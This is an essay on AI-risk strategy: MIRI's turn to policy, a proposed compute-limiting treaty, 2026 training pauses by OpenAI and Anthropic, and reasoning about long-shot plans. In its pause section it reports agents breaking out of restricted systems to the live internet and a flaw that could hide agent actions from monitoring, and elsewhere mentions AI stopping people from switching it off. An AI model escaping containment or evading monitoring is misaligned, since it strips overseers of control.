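By the end of 2020, MIRI's leaders thought the research programme they had started in 2017 had largely failed. Over the next two years they looked for better plans but found none they thought promising. Two things changed in 2023. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more capable than some of MIRI's staff had expected, which suggested that less time remained. Politicians and the public also took the danger more seriously than MIRI had thought they would. At a US Senate forum attended by MIRI's chief executive, the majority leader began by asking participants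 for their probability of doom.

MIRI therefore gave up on one plan but kept its goal. It began to seek an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than humans. If governments would not agree to that yet, they could at least build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to stop a dangerous project later. MIRI thought this policy work was also very unlikely to succeed, but more likely to than any other plan it knew of.

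MIRI kept some of its alignment research going but said it was pessimistic about the results unless policy gave researchers more time. Suppose alignment needs another 20 years of work and AI smarter than humans will arrive in eight. Research alone would finish too late, but if governments halted AI development for 15 years, researchers would have 23 years, which is enough. A successful policy could reopen the window for alignment research, so pursuing policy and pursuing research conflict less than they appear to.

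The evidence for the change was reasonable but not conclusive. Only one research programme had failed, and other groups were trying different methods. Politicians were paying attention, but Kingdon found that attention is only one of the conditions for a decision. One MIRI researcher publicly disagreed with the change. He argued that research remained MIRI's greater advantage over the medium to long term, and that over the next one to three years it could achieve more by influencing AI companies than by hoping for regulation. This is partly a disagreement about MIRI's own contribution, since policy could be the best plan for the world even if MIRI was the wrong organisation to pursue it. An outside critic feared that MIRI would fail to gain political influence and would only put people off technical research.

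MIRI's policy team has since drafted a treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The coalition would ban training any model with more than 10²⁴ computing operations and would monitor training above 10²². Some models that anyone could download had already exceeded the upper limit. The coalition would also track AI chips and forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 leading chips (worth about $500,000 in 2025) outside monitored sites. The halt might last for decades.

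Scher and colleagues believe that the plan would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it now, but acknowledge that the political will does not exist. They also warn that delay makes the plan harder to carry out. As chips spread around the world and more countries learn to make them, inspectors will find it harder to locate them all. Political delay could therefore create a physical obstacle, as it did with atomic energy.

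None of this proves that MIRI was right about alignment research. To test its 2024 judgement, researchers would need to agree in advance on what would count as evidence, such as a method that correctly predicts how a model will behave in situations very unlike its training. The judgement would look too pessimistic if such a method appeared and kept working on new models, and better supported if models became far more capable while every such method failed.

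### Slowing frontier AI in 2026

When MIRI changed its strategy, a deliberate slowdown by the leading AI companies seemed unlikely, but in 2026 two of them stopped some of their own work.

| Company | What it stopped | Length | Reason it gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July | One type of training for models it meant to release | Two weeks | To secure its research systems and extend monitoring |
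| OpenAI, September | Training of its most capable models | 11 days | A model had gained limited access to the internet |
| Anthropic, November | The first stage of training its next model | At least six weeks | To improve safety and security first |

OpenAI announced its July pause in August, when its largest planned training run was still on hold, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared the mood that month to a yellow flag in motor racing, when drivers must slow down and may not overtake. He noted that the comparison was imperfect because the AI companies had no formal agreement to slow down.

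In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies should improve their models' abilities more slowly so that work on preventing the risks could keep up. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI developers had endorsed a slower pace within nine hours.

OpenAI's September pause was its second in three months, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted research systems, and they found previously unknown flaws that let them reach the live internet. OpenAI repaired these and resumed training on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. A short pause can therefore do some good, but it is harder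 to tell whether this one did enough. METR and another group of safety researchers, Redwood Research, separately found a weakness that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from monitoring. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI told them it had fixed the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but they had not checked the repairs.

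In the latest announcements, on 30 November, Anthropic postponed *pre-training*, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, from November until at least January. After training each model that "advances the frontier", it will also wait 14 days before using it for research on making later models more capable (Lotz, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, 2026). Anthropic moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and planned to move more than 100 others. Amodei calls these measures experiments, not permanent commitments (Diario TI, *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*). Smaller research projects continued and will make up for part of the delay (UA.News, *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development*, 2026).

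On the same day, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The company proposed that developers should have to show that their safeguards are adequate before they pass each of a series of capability thresholds. This criterion is fixed in advance if the companies choose the thresholds before their models reach them and somebody else can check the results. OpenAI suggested measuring capability by how well a model predicts text. But according to a longer Chinese version of the UA.News article, the company's chief scientist accepts that laboratories calculate this differently, which makes their figures hard to compare.

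### What one company's pause shows about an industry-wide halt

These pauses show that a leading company can stop training, stay in business and start again, so commercial pressure does not make short pauses impossible. They also show that its leaders will accept some disadvantage. OpenAI said its September pause came at a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

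A halt by the whole industry would require every company to stop at about the same time, stay stopped for as long as the danger lasted, and be able to check that the others had stopped too. OpenAI stopped alone and for 11 days, and complained that it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals followed comparable standards.

The earlier calculation shows that a short pause is only weak evidence that the window for an industry-wide halt is open. A company that has just had a security failure has good reason to pause briefly whether or not such a halt is possible. Suppose the chance of a short pause is 80% if the window is open and 60% if it is closed. Someone who thought there was a 50% chance that the window was closed should lower that to about 43% after seeing the pause. Anthropic's delay is somewhat stronger evidence, because the company denied that any incident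 had caused it. If two rivals stopped together and let inspectors monitor their chips, that would be far stronger evidence, because it is very unlikely to happen if a halt is impossible.

A pause that other countries don't join can also last only a limited time. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A pause by the United States and China without worldwide enforcement might last a couple of years before somebody else caught up. A six-week pause would use up about a quarter of a six-month lead. Companies can therefore repeat short pauses for a while, and OpenAI expects to need more of them, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *OpenAI stanser trening av de nyeste KI-modellene*. But a company that pauses alone cannot stop for years and stay ahead.

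The US government has not agreed to slow down. The Associated Press reported that President Trump responded sceptically to the September appeals and promised at the end of that month never to "stifle" AI. The White House accord that leading companies signed is voluntary. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip-maker Nvidia, also disagrees that the industry needs to slow down, and his company would sell fewer chips if the industry did.

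Competition law may be another obstacle. If rivals agreed on their own to slow down, a court might treat them as a cartel, and OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be legal. Congress could remove this obstacle by passing a law but has not done so. Lotz notes, however, that the balance of power in Washington will soon shift and that calls for new restrictions are growing. One administration's refusal is weak evidence of what the next Congress, or a government responding to a serious accident, would do.

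In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that its benefits are great and that companies can build it safely. These are mostly reasons not to want a halt. Only the first bears on whether a halt is feasible, and it would be much weaker if China also agreed to stop. A person can reasonably hold both views, but they need separate evidence.

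Amodei wants a law that applies to every frontier developer because he thinks voluntary action is not enough. Developers would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to build its successors, except for safety work, and a regulator could extend the wait. The regulator could also block training or release if a model passed a capability threshold without matching improvements in safety. Amodei leaves the thresholds to the regulator, and until it sets them, nobody can tell which model would trigger a stop.

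Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that this approach is enough. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he objects that Anthropic's attempt to raise safety standards by competing at the front leads others to race towards superintelligence too, and that the standards it sets are far too low. If he is right, a slower race could still end in disaster, and the pauses would be progress towards too modest a goal. So people who disagree about whether "the window for slowing AI" is open may have different goals in mind. The window for short delays is plainly open, and the window for a law that sets the pace may be. There is much less evidence that governments could still agree on a long worldwide halt.

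### Can lost political will return?

The main obstacle to a long halt is a lack of will, and writers on AI risk disagree about whether a lack of will can ever create a point of no return. One writer distinguishes a hard point of no return from a soft one. The hard point comes when AI systems are powerful enough to stop people from turning them off. The soft point comes when people could still turn the systems off but no longer want to, because the economy, the armed forces or their own relationships have come to depend on them. The writer expects the soft point to come first and thinks it would be about as difficult to recover from as the hard one.

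A critic replied that governments that won't restrain AI today might do so in five years and change their minds again later, so it makes little sense to speak of a point of no return. Mass unemployment might bring opponents of AI to power in a democracy, or the Chinese leadership might decide that superintelligence threatened its rule and demand negotiations. The writer answered that by the soft point of no return, AI and the companies behind it would have captured governments so completely that they had no independent will left to recover.

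Another participant wondered whether the soft point had already passed. OpenAI withdrew its model GPT-4o when it released GPT-5, then brought GPT-4o back for paying customers because so many people liked it. This shows that users can become attached to a model and that a company may give in to them, but not that a government would be unable to shut down a system it believed to be dangerous.

The two sides are describing different situations. If politicians could act but don't want to, the window is open, and its value depends on the chance that they change their minds in time. If they couldn't do anything even if they changed their minds tomorrow, the window has closed. Anyone who claims that a soft point of no return has passed should therefore say what power has been lost. For example, voters might no longer be able to remove the government, officials might no longer know where the chips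 are, or switching the systems off might cause hospitals and power grids to fail within hours.

Political will can also run out for good this way, as Kokotajlo warned when he argued that people could lose their influence long before any AI takeover. Each year that governments remain indifferent may leave more AI systems in place and more chips that inspectors can't track, until a change of mind comes too late to matter. Suppose governments have a 15% chance each year of becoming willing to agree to a halt, and inspectors could enforce one only if it were agreed within five years. The chance of an enforceable halt is then about 56%. If the spread of chips shortens the five years to two, the chance falls to about 28%, even though governments are just as likely to change their minds in any given year.

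## Choosing what to do when success looks very unlikely

A 28% chance of halting a dangerous technology is worth pursuing. But some people who work on AI risk think humanity's chance of survival rounds to 0%. They have to decide whether to keep trying, change plans or stop.

### The logistic success curve

Suppose a country can stop the pine beetle by itself if it fells enough infected trees before the summer. Nobody knows how many hectares are enough. The foresters' middle estimate is 50,000, and they think much higher or lower figures are unlikely. If the country fells x hectares, they put the chance of success at:

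p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(x − 50,000)/5,000))

| Felling already arranged (hectares) | Chance of success | Chance with 5,000 more | Gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27,000 | 1% | 2.7% | 1.7 |
| 40,000 | 12% | 27% | 15 |
| 50,000 | 50% | 73% | 23 |
| 60,000 | 88% | 95% | 7 |
| 73,000 | 99% | 99.6% | 0.6 |

On a graph, the chance follows an S-shaped *logistic success curve*, nearly flat at the bottom, steep in the middle and nearly flat again at the top. The *log odds*, ln[p/(1 − p)], follow a straight line instead. Every 5,000 hectares adds 1 to them, wherever the country starts. For a small gain:

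rise in the chance of success ≈ p(1 − p) × gain in log odds

A small gain in the log odds of success raises the chance of success, p, by about p(1 − p) times that gain. This multiplier is 0.25 when the chance is 50% and about 0.01 when it is 1%, so the same gain raises the chance about 25 times as much at 50%. Felling another 500 hectares adds 0.1 to the log odds, which raises a 50% chance by 2.5 percentage points and a 1% chance by 0.1 points.

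The rule holds only for small steps. If the country could fell another 23,000 hectares, its chance of success would rise from 1% to 50%, as large a gain as going from 50% to 99%. Planners near the bottom of the curve should therefore work out how much all the available effort, including other people's, would raise the chance of success before they reject the first step as worthless.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, used the curve in a 2017 dialogue, *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, to explain why some projects are beyond help. In the dialogue, a security expert hears about a start-up whose drones will buy and sell goods in countries with poor markets. Its boss isn't worried about security. An investor begs the expert to help, because raising the chance of secure drones from 0% to 10% would be very valuable. The expert replies that the odds against this are a million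 to one, and that polite advice might improve them to 200,000 to one.

Her advice would raise the chance of success from about one in a million to about five in a million. If the project had started with a 15% chance, the same fivefold improvement in the odds would have raised it to 47%. To get the drone project to 10%, she would have to make more than seven fivefold improvements in a row. The investor wrongly assumed that hard work adds the same number of percentage points to any project's chance of success.

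### When the curve is a poor guide

The curve fits problems where many contributions add up towards an unknown threshold and people's estimates of that threshold cluster around a middle value, but some problems are structured differently.

Suppose a second team is testing a fungus to kill the beetles, and the fungus has a 3% chance of working whether or not the felling succeeds. If felling has a 1% chance of success, the fungus adds almost 3 percentage points to the chance of saving the forest. If felling has a 50% chance, the fungus adds only 1.5 points, because in half the cases where it works, felling would have saved the forest anyway. An independent long shot is therefore worth most when the main plan is likely to fail, which is the opposite of what the lower half of the curve implies.

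The curve also misleads if success has a further requirement. If the neighbouring country has to help too, and there is a 10% chance that it will, no amount of felling can raise the overall chance above 10%. After a hard deadline has passed, the chance is zero and more effort cannot raise it.

If returns are logarithmic, as in Cotton-Barratt's models, the first researchers add the most and the curve has no flat stretch at the start.

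*Defence from extinction and log-odds* (2021) considers a disaster that has to get through several layers of defence. If three independent layers each fail 10% of the time, the disaster gets through 0.1% of the time, and halving any one layer's failure rate halves the risk. When the risk is this small, its log odds are roughly the sum of the logarithms of the failure rates, so the effects of improving different layers add up. This approximation no longer holds if each layer fails 90% of the time. Halving one failure rate then cuts the risk from 73% to 36% and changes the log odds by more than twice as much as in the 10% case.

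The post's author was unsure whether log odds are useful for setting priorities. Log odds measure progress better than they measure value. Cutting a risk from 20% to 10% prevents ten times as many deaths on average as cutting it from 2% to 1%, although both roughly halve the odds.

### Aiming at log odds

In April 2022 Yudkowsky wrote that humanity was not going to solve alignment. He thought people would struggle to stay motivated if doubling the chance of survival still left it rounding to 0%. He suggested that they instead try to help humanity "die with dignity", and measure dignity in log odds of survival. On this measure, a project that doubles a very small chance of survival earns one bit of dignity, no matter how small the chance was.

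Yudkowsky still wanted people to keep trying, since giving up would not improve the log odds. Enough bits, or doublings of the odds, could even add up to survival. From a 1 in 10,000 chance, ten doublings would give a 9% chance and thirteen would give 45%. He expected far fewer, but he thought earlier work would determine whether people could take advantage of a lucky surprise.

Some readers took Yudkowsky's essay for a joke because he published it on April Fool's Day. Jeffrey Ladish, who works on AI risk, reports in *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs* that he has heard Yudkowsky make basically all the same points on other days. According to *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”*, Yudkowsky later said that the essay was about fighting for changes in log odds and that he never tried to give an absolute number in it.

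People who disagree about the outlook can still agree about progress if they measure it in log odds, as participants in the discussion of the essay pointed out. After a major advance in alignment, an optimist might lower their estimate of the risk of disaster from 20% to 10%, and a pessimist from 99% to 98%. The optimist thinks half the risk has gone and the pessimist only about a hundredth of it, but both have roughly halved their estimate of the odds of disaster. Similarly, two people trying to open a combination lock can agree that finding the first digit makes a random guess ten times as likely to work, even if one thinks the lock has three dials and the other ten.

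Somebody trying to maximise average log odds would make bad choices. Suppose one policy gives a 0.5% chance of survival, and another is equally likely to give 0.1% or 1%. The second policy is better, because it gives 0.55% on average. But its average log odds are −5.75, compared with −5.29 for the first, so they would choose the first. By the same arithmetic, they would have a reason not to find out how bad the situation is.

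One reply was that log odds are a short-term guide for people who expect many more opportunities to improve the situation, just as gamblers who will bet again tomorrow risk only part of their money today. On this view, the ultimate aim is still the highest probability of success, so people can use log odds to compare small contributions but should compare whole policies by probability.

Paul Christiano also recommends that people who see little hope try to improve the log odds of success. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, he calls this a robust way to benefit from lucky breaks in a world that is hard to predict. But he thinks Yudkowsky is far too confident that alignment is so difficult, because society has put very little effort into the problem so far and MIRI's failure to solve one part of it is weak evidence that nobody can.

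### Convenient assumptions

Another response to bad odds is to assume that things are better than they look. In Yudkowsky's dialogue, the investor wonders whether to assume that everything the expert has told her is false, since she will probably fail if it is true. She admits that she reasons this way whenever victory seems unlikely enough.

The expert could just about accept someone making such an assumption once in a lifetime, but the assumptions accumulate. If a plan relies on five independent assumptions, each with a 30% chance of being true, the chance that all five are true is only 0.24% (0.3⁵). Christiano adds that even if alignment turns out to be easy, people who simply assumed it would be will probably be wrong about why.

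A plan that relies on a convenient assumption can also do harm if the assumption is false. Suppose careful work has a 4% chance of success. A desperate scheme would raise this to 44% if a certain assumption is true. If it is false, the scheme would lower the chance to 1% by using up money and making enemies. The assumption has a 5% chance of being true, so the average effect is:

0.05 × 40 − 0.95 × 3 = −0.85 percentage points

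The scheme looks excellent to somebody who has made the assumption, but it lowers the overall chance of success. It would raise that chance only if the assumption were more than about 7% likely to be true.

Yudkowsky also thinks people greatly overestimate how likely their schemes are to work. He estimates that an alignment scheme that looks certain to work in theory, even to him, has perhaps a 50% chance of working in practice, and one that looks 40% likely to work has no chance. He gives no data for these figures, and a planner who applied them to everything would rarely start anything. They are still a useful warning about untested plans, which often run into unforeseen problems.

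### Playing to your outs

Ladish accepts Yudkowsky's aim but finds his slogan depressing. He prefers "playing to your outs", a phrase from the card game Magic: The Gathering. An *out* is a card that would let a losing player win. Suppose a player will lose unless her next card is one of two outs among the 40 cards left in her deck. She could use her remaining resources to limit the damage this turn and lose anyway, or she could save them so that she can win if she draws an out, which gives her a 5% chance.

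People trying to prevent a catastrophe may not know of any outs. Ladish therefore expects that they might spend most of their time looking for some, such as a new approach to alignment, exceptionally talented researchers or policies that would give everyone more time.

He distinguishes this from making convenient assumptions. If every successful plan requires a certain step, people can work on that step without pretending the rest will go well. Suppose humanity can avoid disaster only if governments slow AI down and researchers then solve alignment. A researcher can work on alignment while believing a slowdown is only 10% likely. But if she spent money she would receive only after a slowdown, she would be making the investor's mistake.

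Which slogan works better seems to depend on the person. One reader said Yudkowsky's essay had finally convinced them to try to solve alignment, while another thought aiming to die with dignity was the same as giving up. Ladish expects his own version to suit more people but recognises that some will prefer Yudkowsky's.

Critics of Ladish's phrase pointed out that a card player knows what is in her deck, whereas people facing a real danger know only the outs they have thought of. Suppose a planner sees one out with a 2% chance of success, and the outs nobody has thought of yet have a combined 5% chance. A drastic scheme would raise the known out's chance to 4% but eliminate the others, perhaps by discrediting everyone who works on the problem. The scheme would lower the total chance of success from about 7% to 4%, but the planner would think it doubled the chance because she counted only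 the out she knew about.

Ladish warns against crazy or violent plans, most of which he thinks are unlikely to work. One critic doubted that a warning was enough, because it is much easier to think of a plan that does enormous damage than one that solves the problem, so a few reckless readers could do more harm than many sensible ones do good. Another critic feared that a hundred people pursuing different unlikely routes to success would get in each other's way.

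Both objections are reasons to prefer work that would help with many outs, including unknown ones. Extra time and trained researchers would be useful under almost any plan. One participant compared this kind of work to tidying up a program when nobody knows where the bugs are.

### Weighting scenarios by impact

Planners can take unlikely scenarios seriously without pretending they are likely by estimating each scenario's probability and leverage separately and then multiplying them, as when dividing effort between early and late AI. One writer calls this weighting by impact and contrasts it with conditioning on impact, which means planning only for scenarios where the work matters.

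Suppose a project would double the odds of success in each of three scenarios.

| Scenario | Probability | Chance of success now | Chance with the project | Gain (percentage points) | Probability × gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopeless | 90% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| Contested | 8% | 50% | 66.7% | 16.7 | 1.33 |
| Easy | 2% | 95% | 97.4% | 2.4 | 0.05 |

The project raises the overall chance of success from 6.0% to 7.5%. About 90% of the gain comes from the contested scenario, which is only 8% likely.

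A planner who considered only the most likely scenario would put the gain at 0.1 points, about 15 times too low, and might give up. A planner who assumed the contested scenario was real would put it at 16.7 points, about 11 times too high. This second planner would choose the project over a rival that would add 3 points in every scenario, even though the rival is twice as good.

Planners should also keep monitoring scenarios that seem hopeless, because that judgment may be wrong. If a discovery turned a tenth of the hopeless cases into contested ones, the contested scenario would become 17% likely and the project's gain would double to about 3 points. People who had stopped thinking about the hopeless scenario might not notice such a discovery.

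### When to stop

People who abandon a project can spend their effort on something else, so the time to stop depends on what else they could do. The simplest rule is to continue while:

chance of success × value of success > value of the best other use of the effort

The writer who recommends weighting by impact gives the example of a card player who values a win at $100 and values the benefits of resigning early, such as more time for something enjoyable, at $1. She should keep playing at a 3% chance of winning, when playing on is worth $3, but resign once her chance falls below 1%. At 0.5%, for example, playing on is worth 50 cents, which is less than the $1 she gets from resigning.

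Outside card games, the rule usually needs an adjustment, because a campaign may succeed without one of its members, while a player who resigns cannot win. If a campaign has a 3% chance of success with a member's help and a 2.9% chance without it, she should estimate what her help is worth by multiplying the value of success by 0.1 percentage points, not by 3%.

The simple rule can also tell people to stop too soon if they are about to learn something. Suppose the player's chance of winning is 0.8%. There is a 10% chance that her next card will raise it to 8%, and any other card will make winning impossible. If she looks at the card before deciding, resigning will be worth only 90 cents, because she will have used up some time. Playing one more turn is then worth:

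0.1 × $8 + 0.9 × $0.90 = $1.61

This is better than resigning now for $1, even though her chance of winning is below 1%.

When the goal is human survival, success is so valuable that the rule may seem to forbid ever stopping. One reader of Yudkowsky's essay imagined a person who devotes their life to building a time machine because it would be immensely valuable, and who cannot bear to give up as the prospects get worse. Comparing a project with other ways of reaching the same goal, or an equally important one, avoids this problem. The value of success is then the same for each option, so only the chances of success matter. MIRI made this kind of comparison when it put policy ahead of alignment research.

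People can also reduce their effort without stopping. Yudkowsky wrote that he had worked hardest when he thought the chance of survival was around 50%, had burned himself out to some degree, and was now trying a little less hard. This makes sense on the logistic curve, where extra work achieves most in the middle, when the chance of success is near 50%. But applying this reasoning requires knowing roughly where humanity is on the curve, and Christiano would put it much nearer the middle than Yudkowsky does.

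### When the estimate itself is uncertain

Suppose the card player thinks her chance of winning is probably 0.1%, but there is a 1 in 4 chance that she has misread the game and her chance of winning is really 5%. The weighted average is about 1.3%, so she should play on. If she used only the most likely figure, she would resign.

Uncertainty can also be a reason to stop earlier. People who compare many long shots and pick the one that looks best tend to pick one they have overestimated. If half the plans that seem to have a 1.5% chance of working have a hidden flaw that makes them impossible, and the estimate is right for the rest, their average chance is 0.75%. In the card game, that would be low enough to resign.

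When a plan's estimated chance of success is extremely small, the chance that the reasoning is wrong can matter more than the estimate. Suppose a calculation gives a plan a one in a billion chance of success. If there is a 1% chance that the calculation is badly wrong, and the plan's real chance in that case is 2%, the overall chance is about 1 in 5,000, which is 200,000 times the original figure.

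But the mistake could go the other way. If there is also a 1% chance that the plan would do harm and lower humanity's chance of survival by 3 percentage points, its average effect is negative:

0.01 × 2 − 0.01 × 3 = −0.01 percentage points

So a tiny chance of enormous benefit is a good reason to act only if the plan's possible harm is smaller still.

### Moral limits on means

People who believe that failure is almost certain may feel free to lie, steal or use violence. In the discussion of Yudkowsky's essay, one commenter argued that people should break moral rules if doing so would improve the odds of survival by even 1 in 100,000. Another summarised Yudkowsky's answer that most people misjudge such small effects and often mistake harm for help.

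A pessimist's scheme could do the most damage if the pessimist is wrong about the outlook. Suppose a pessimist thinks humanity has a 1% chance of survival and that an illegal scheme would double it. An optimist thinks the chance is 80% and that the scheme would halve it by destroying trust between governments and researchers. If the pessimist accepts a 10% chance that the optimist is right, the average effect of the scheme is:

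0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 40 = −3.1 percentage points

Even if the scheme worked as well as the pessimist expects, it would raise the chance of survival only if the optimist had less than about a 2.4% chance of being right.

Yudkowsky gives a further reason not to lie about how much hope there is. If a way to survive does appear, people will have to cooperate to use it, and they won't believe those who deceived them earlier. He also sees no point in breaking his principles for a plan that will fail anyway.

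These arguments assume that the forbidden plan would probably fail or backfire. A strict moral limit rules out certain means even if they would work, so the decision to stop should depend only on the chance of success without them. Suppose the card player has a 0.5% chance of winning honestly and a 30% chance if she cheats. If she won't cheat, she should resign, because her chance of winning is only 0.5%.

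She would do well to set the limit before the game starts, because a player who is about to lose is in a bad position to judge whether cheating would be justified just this once.
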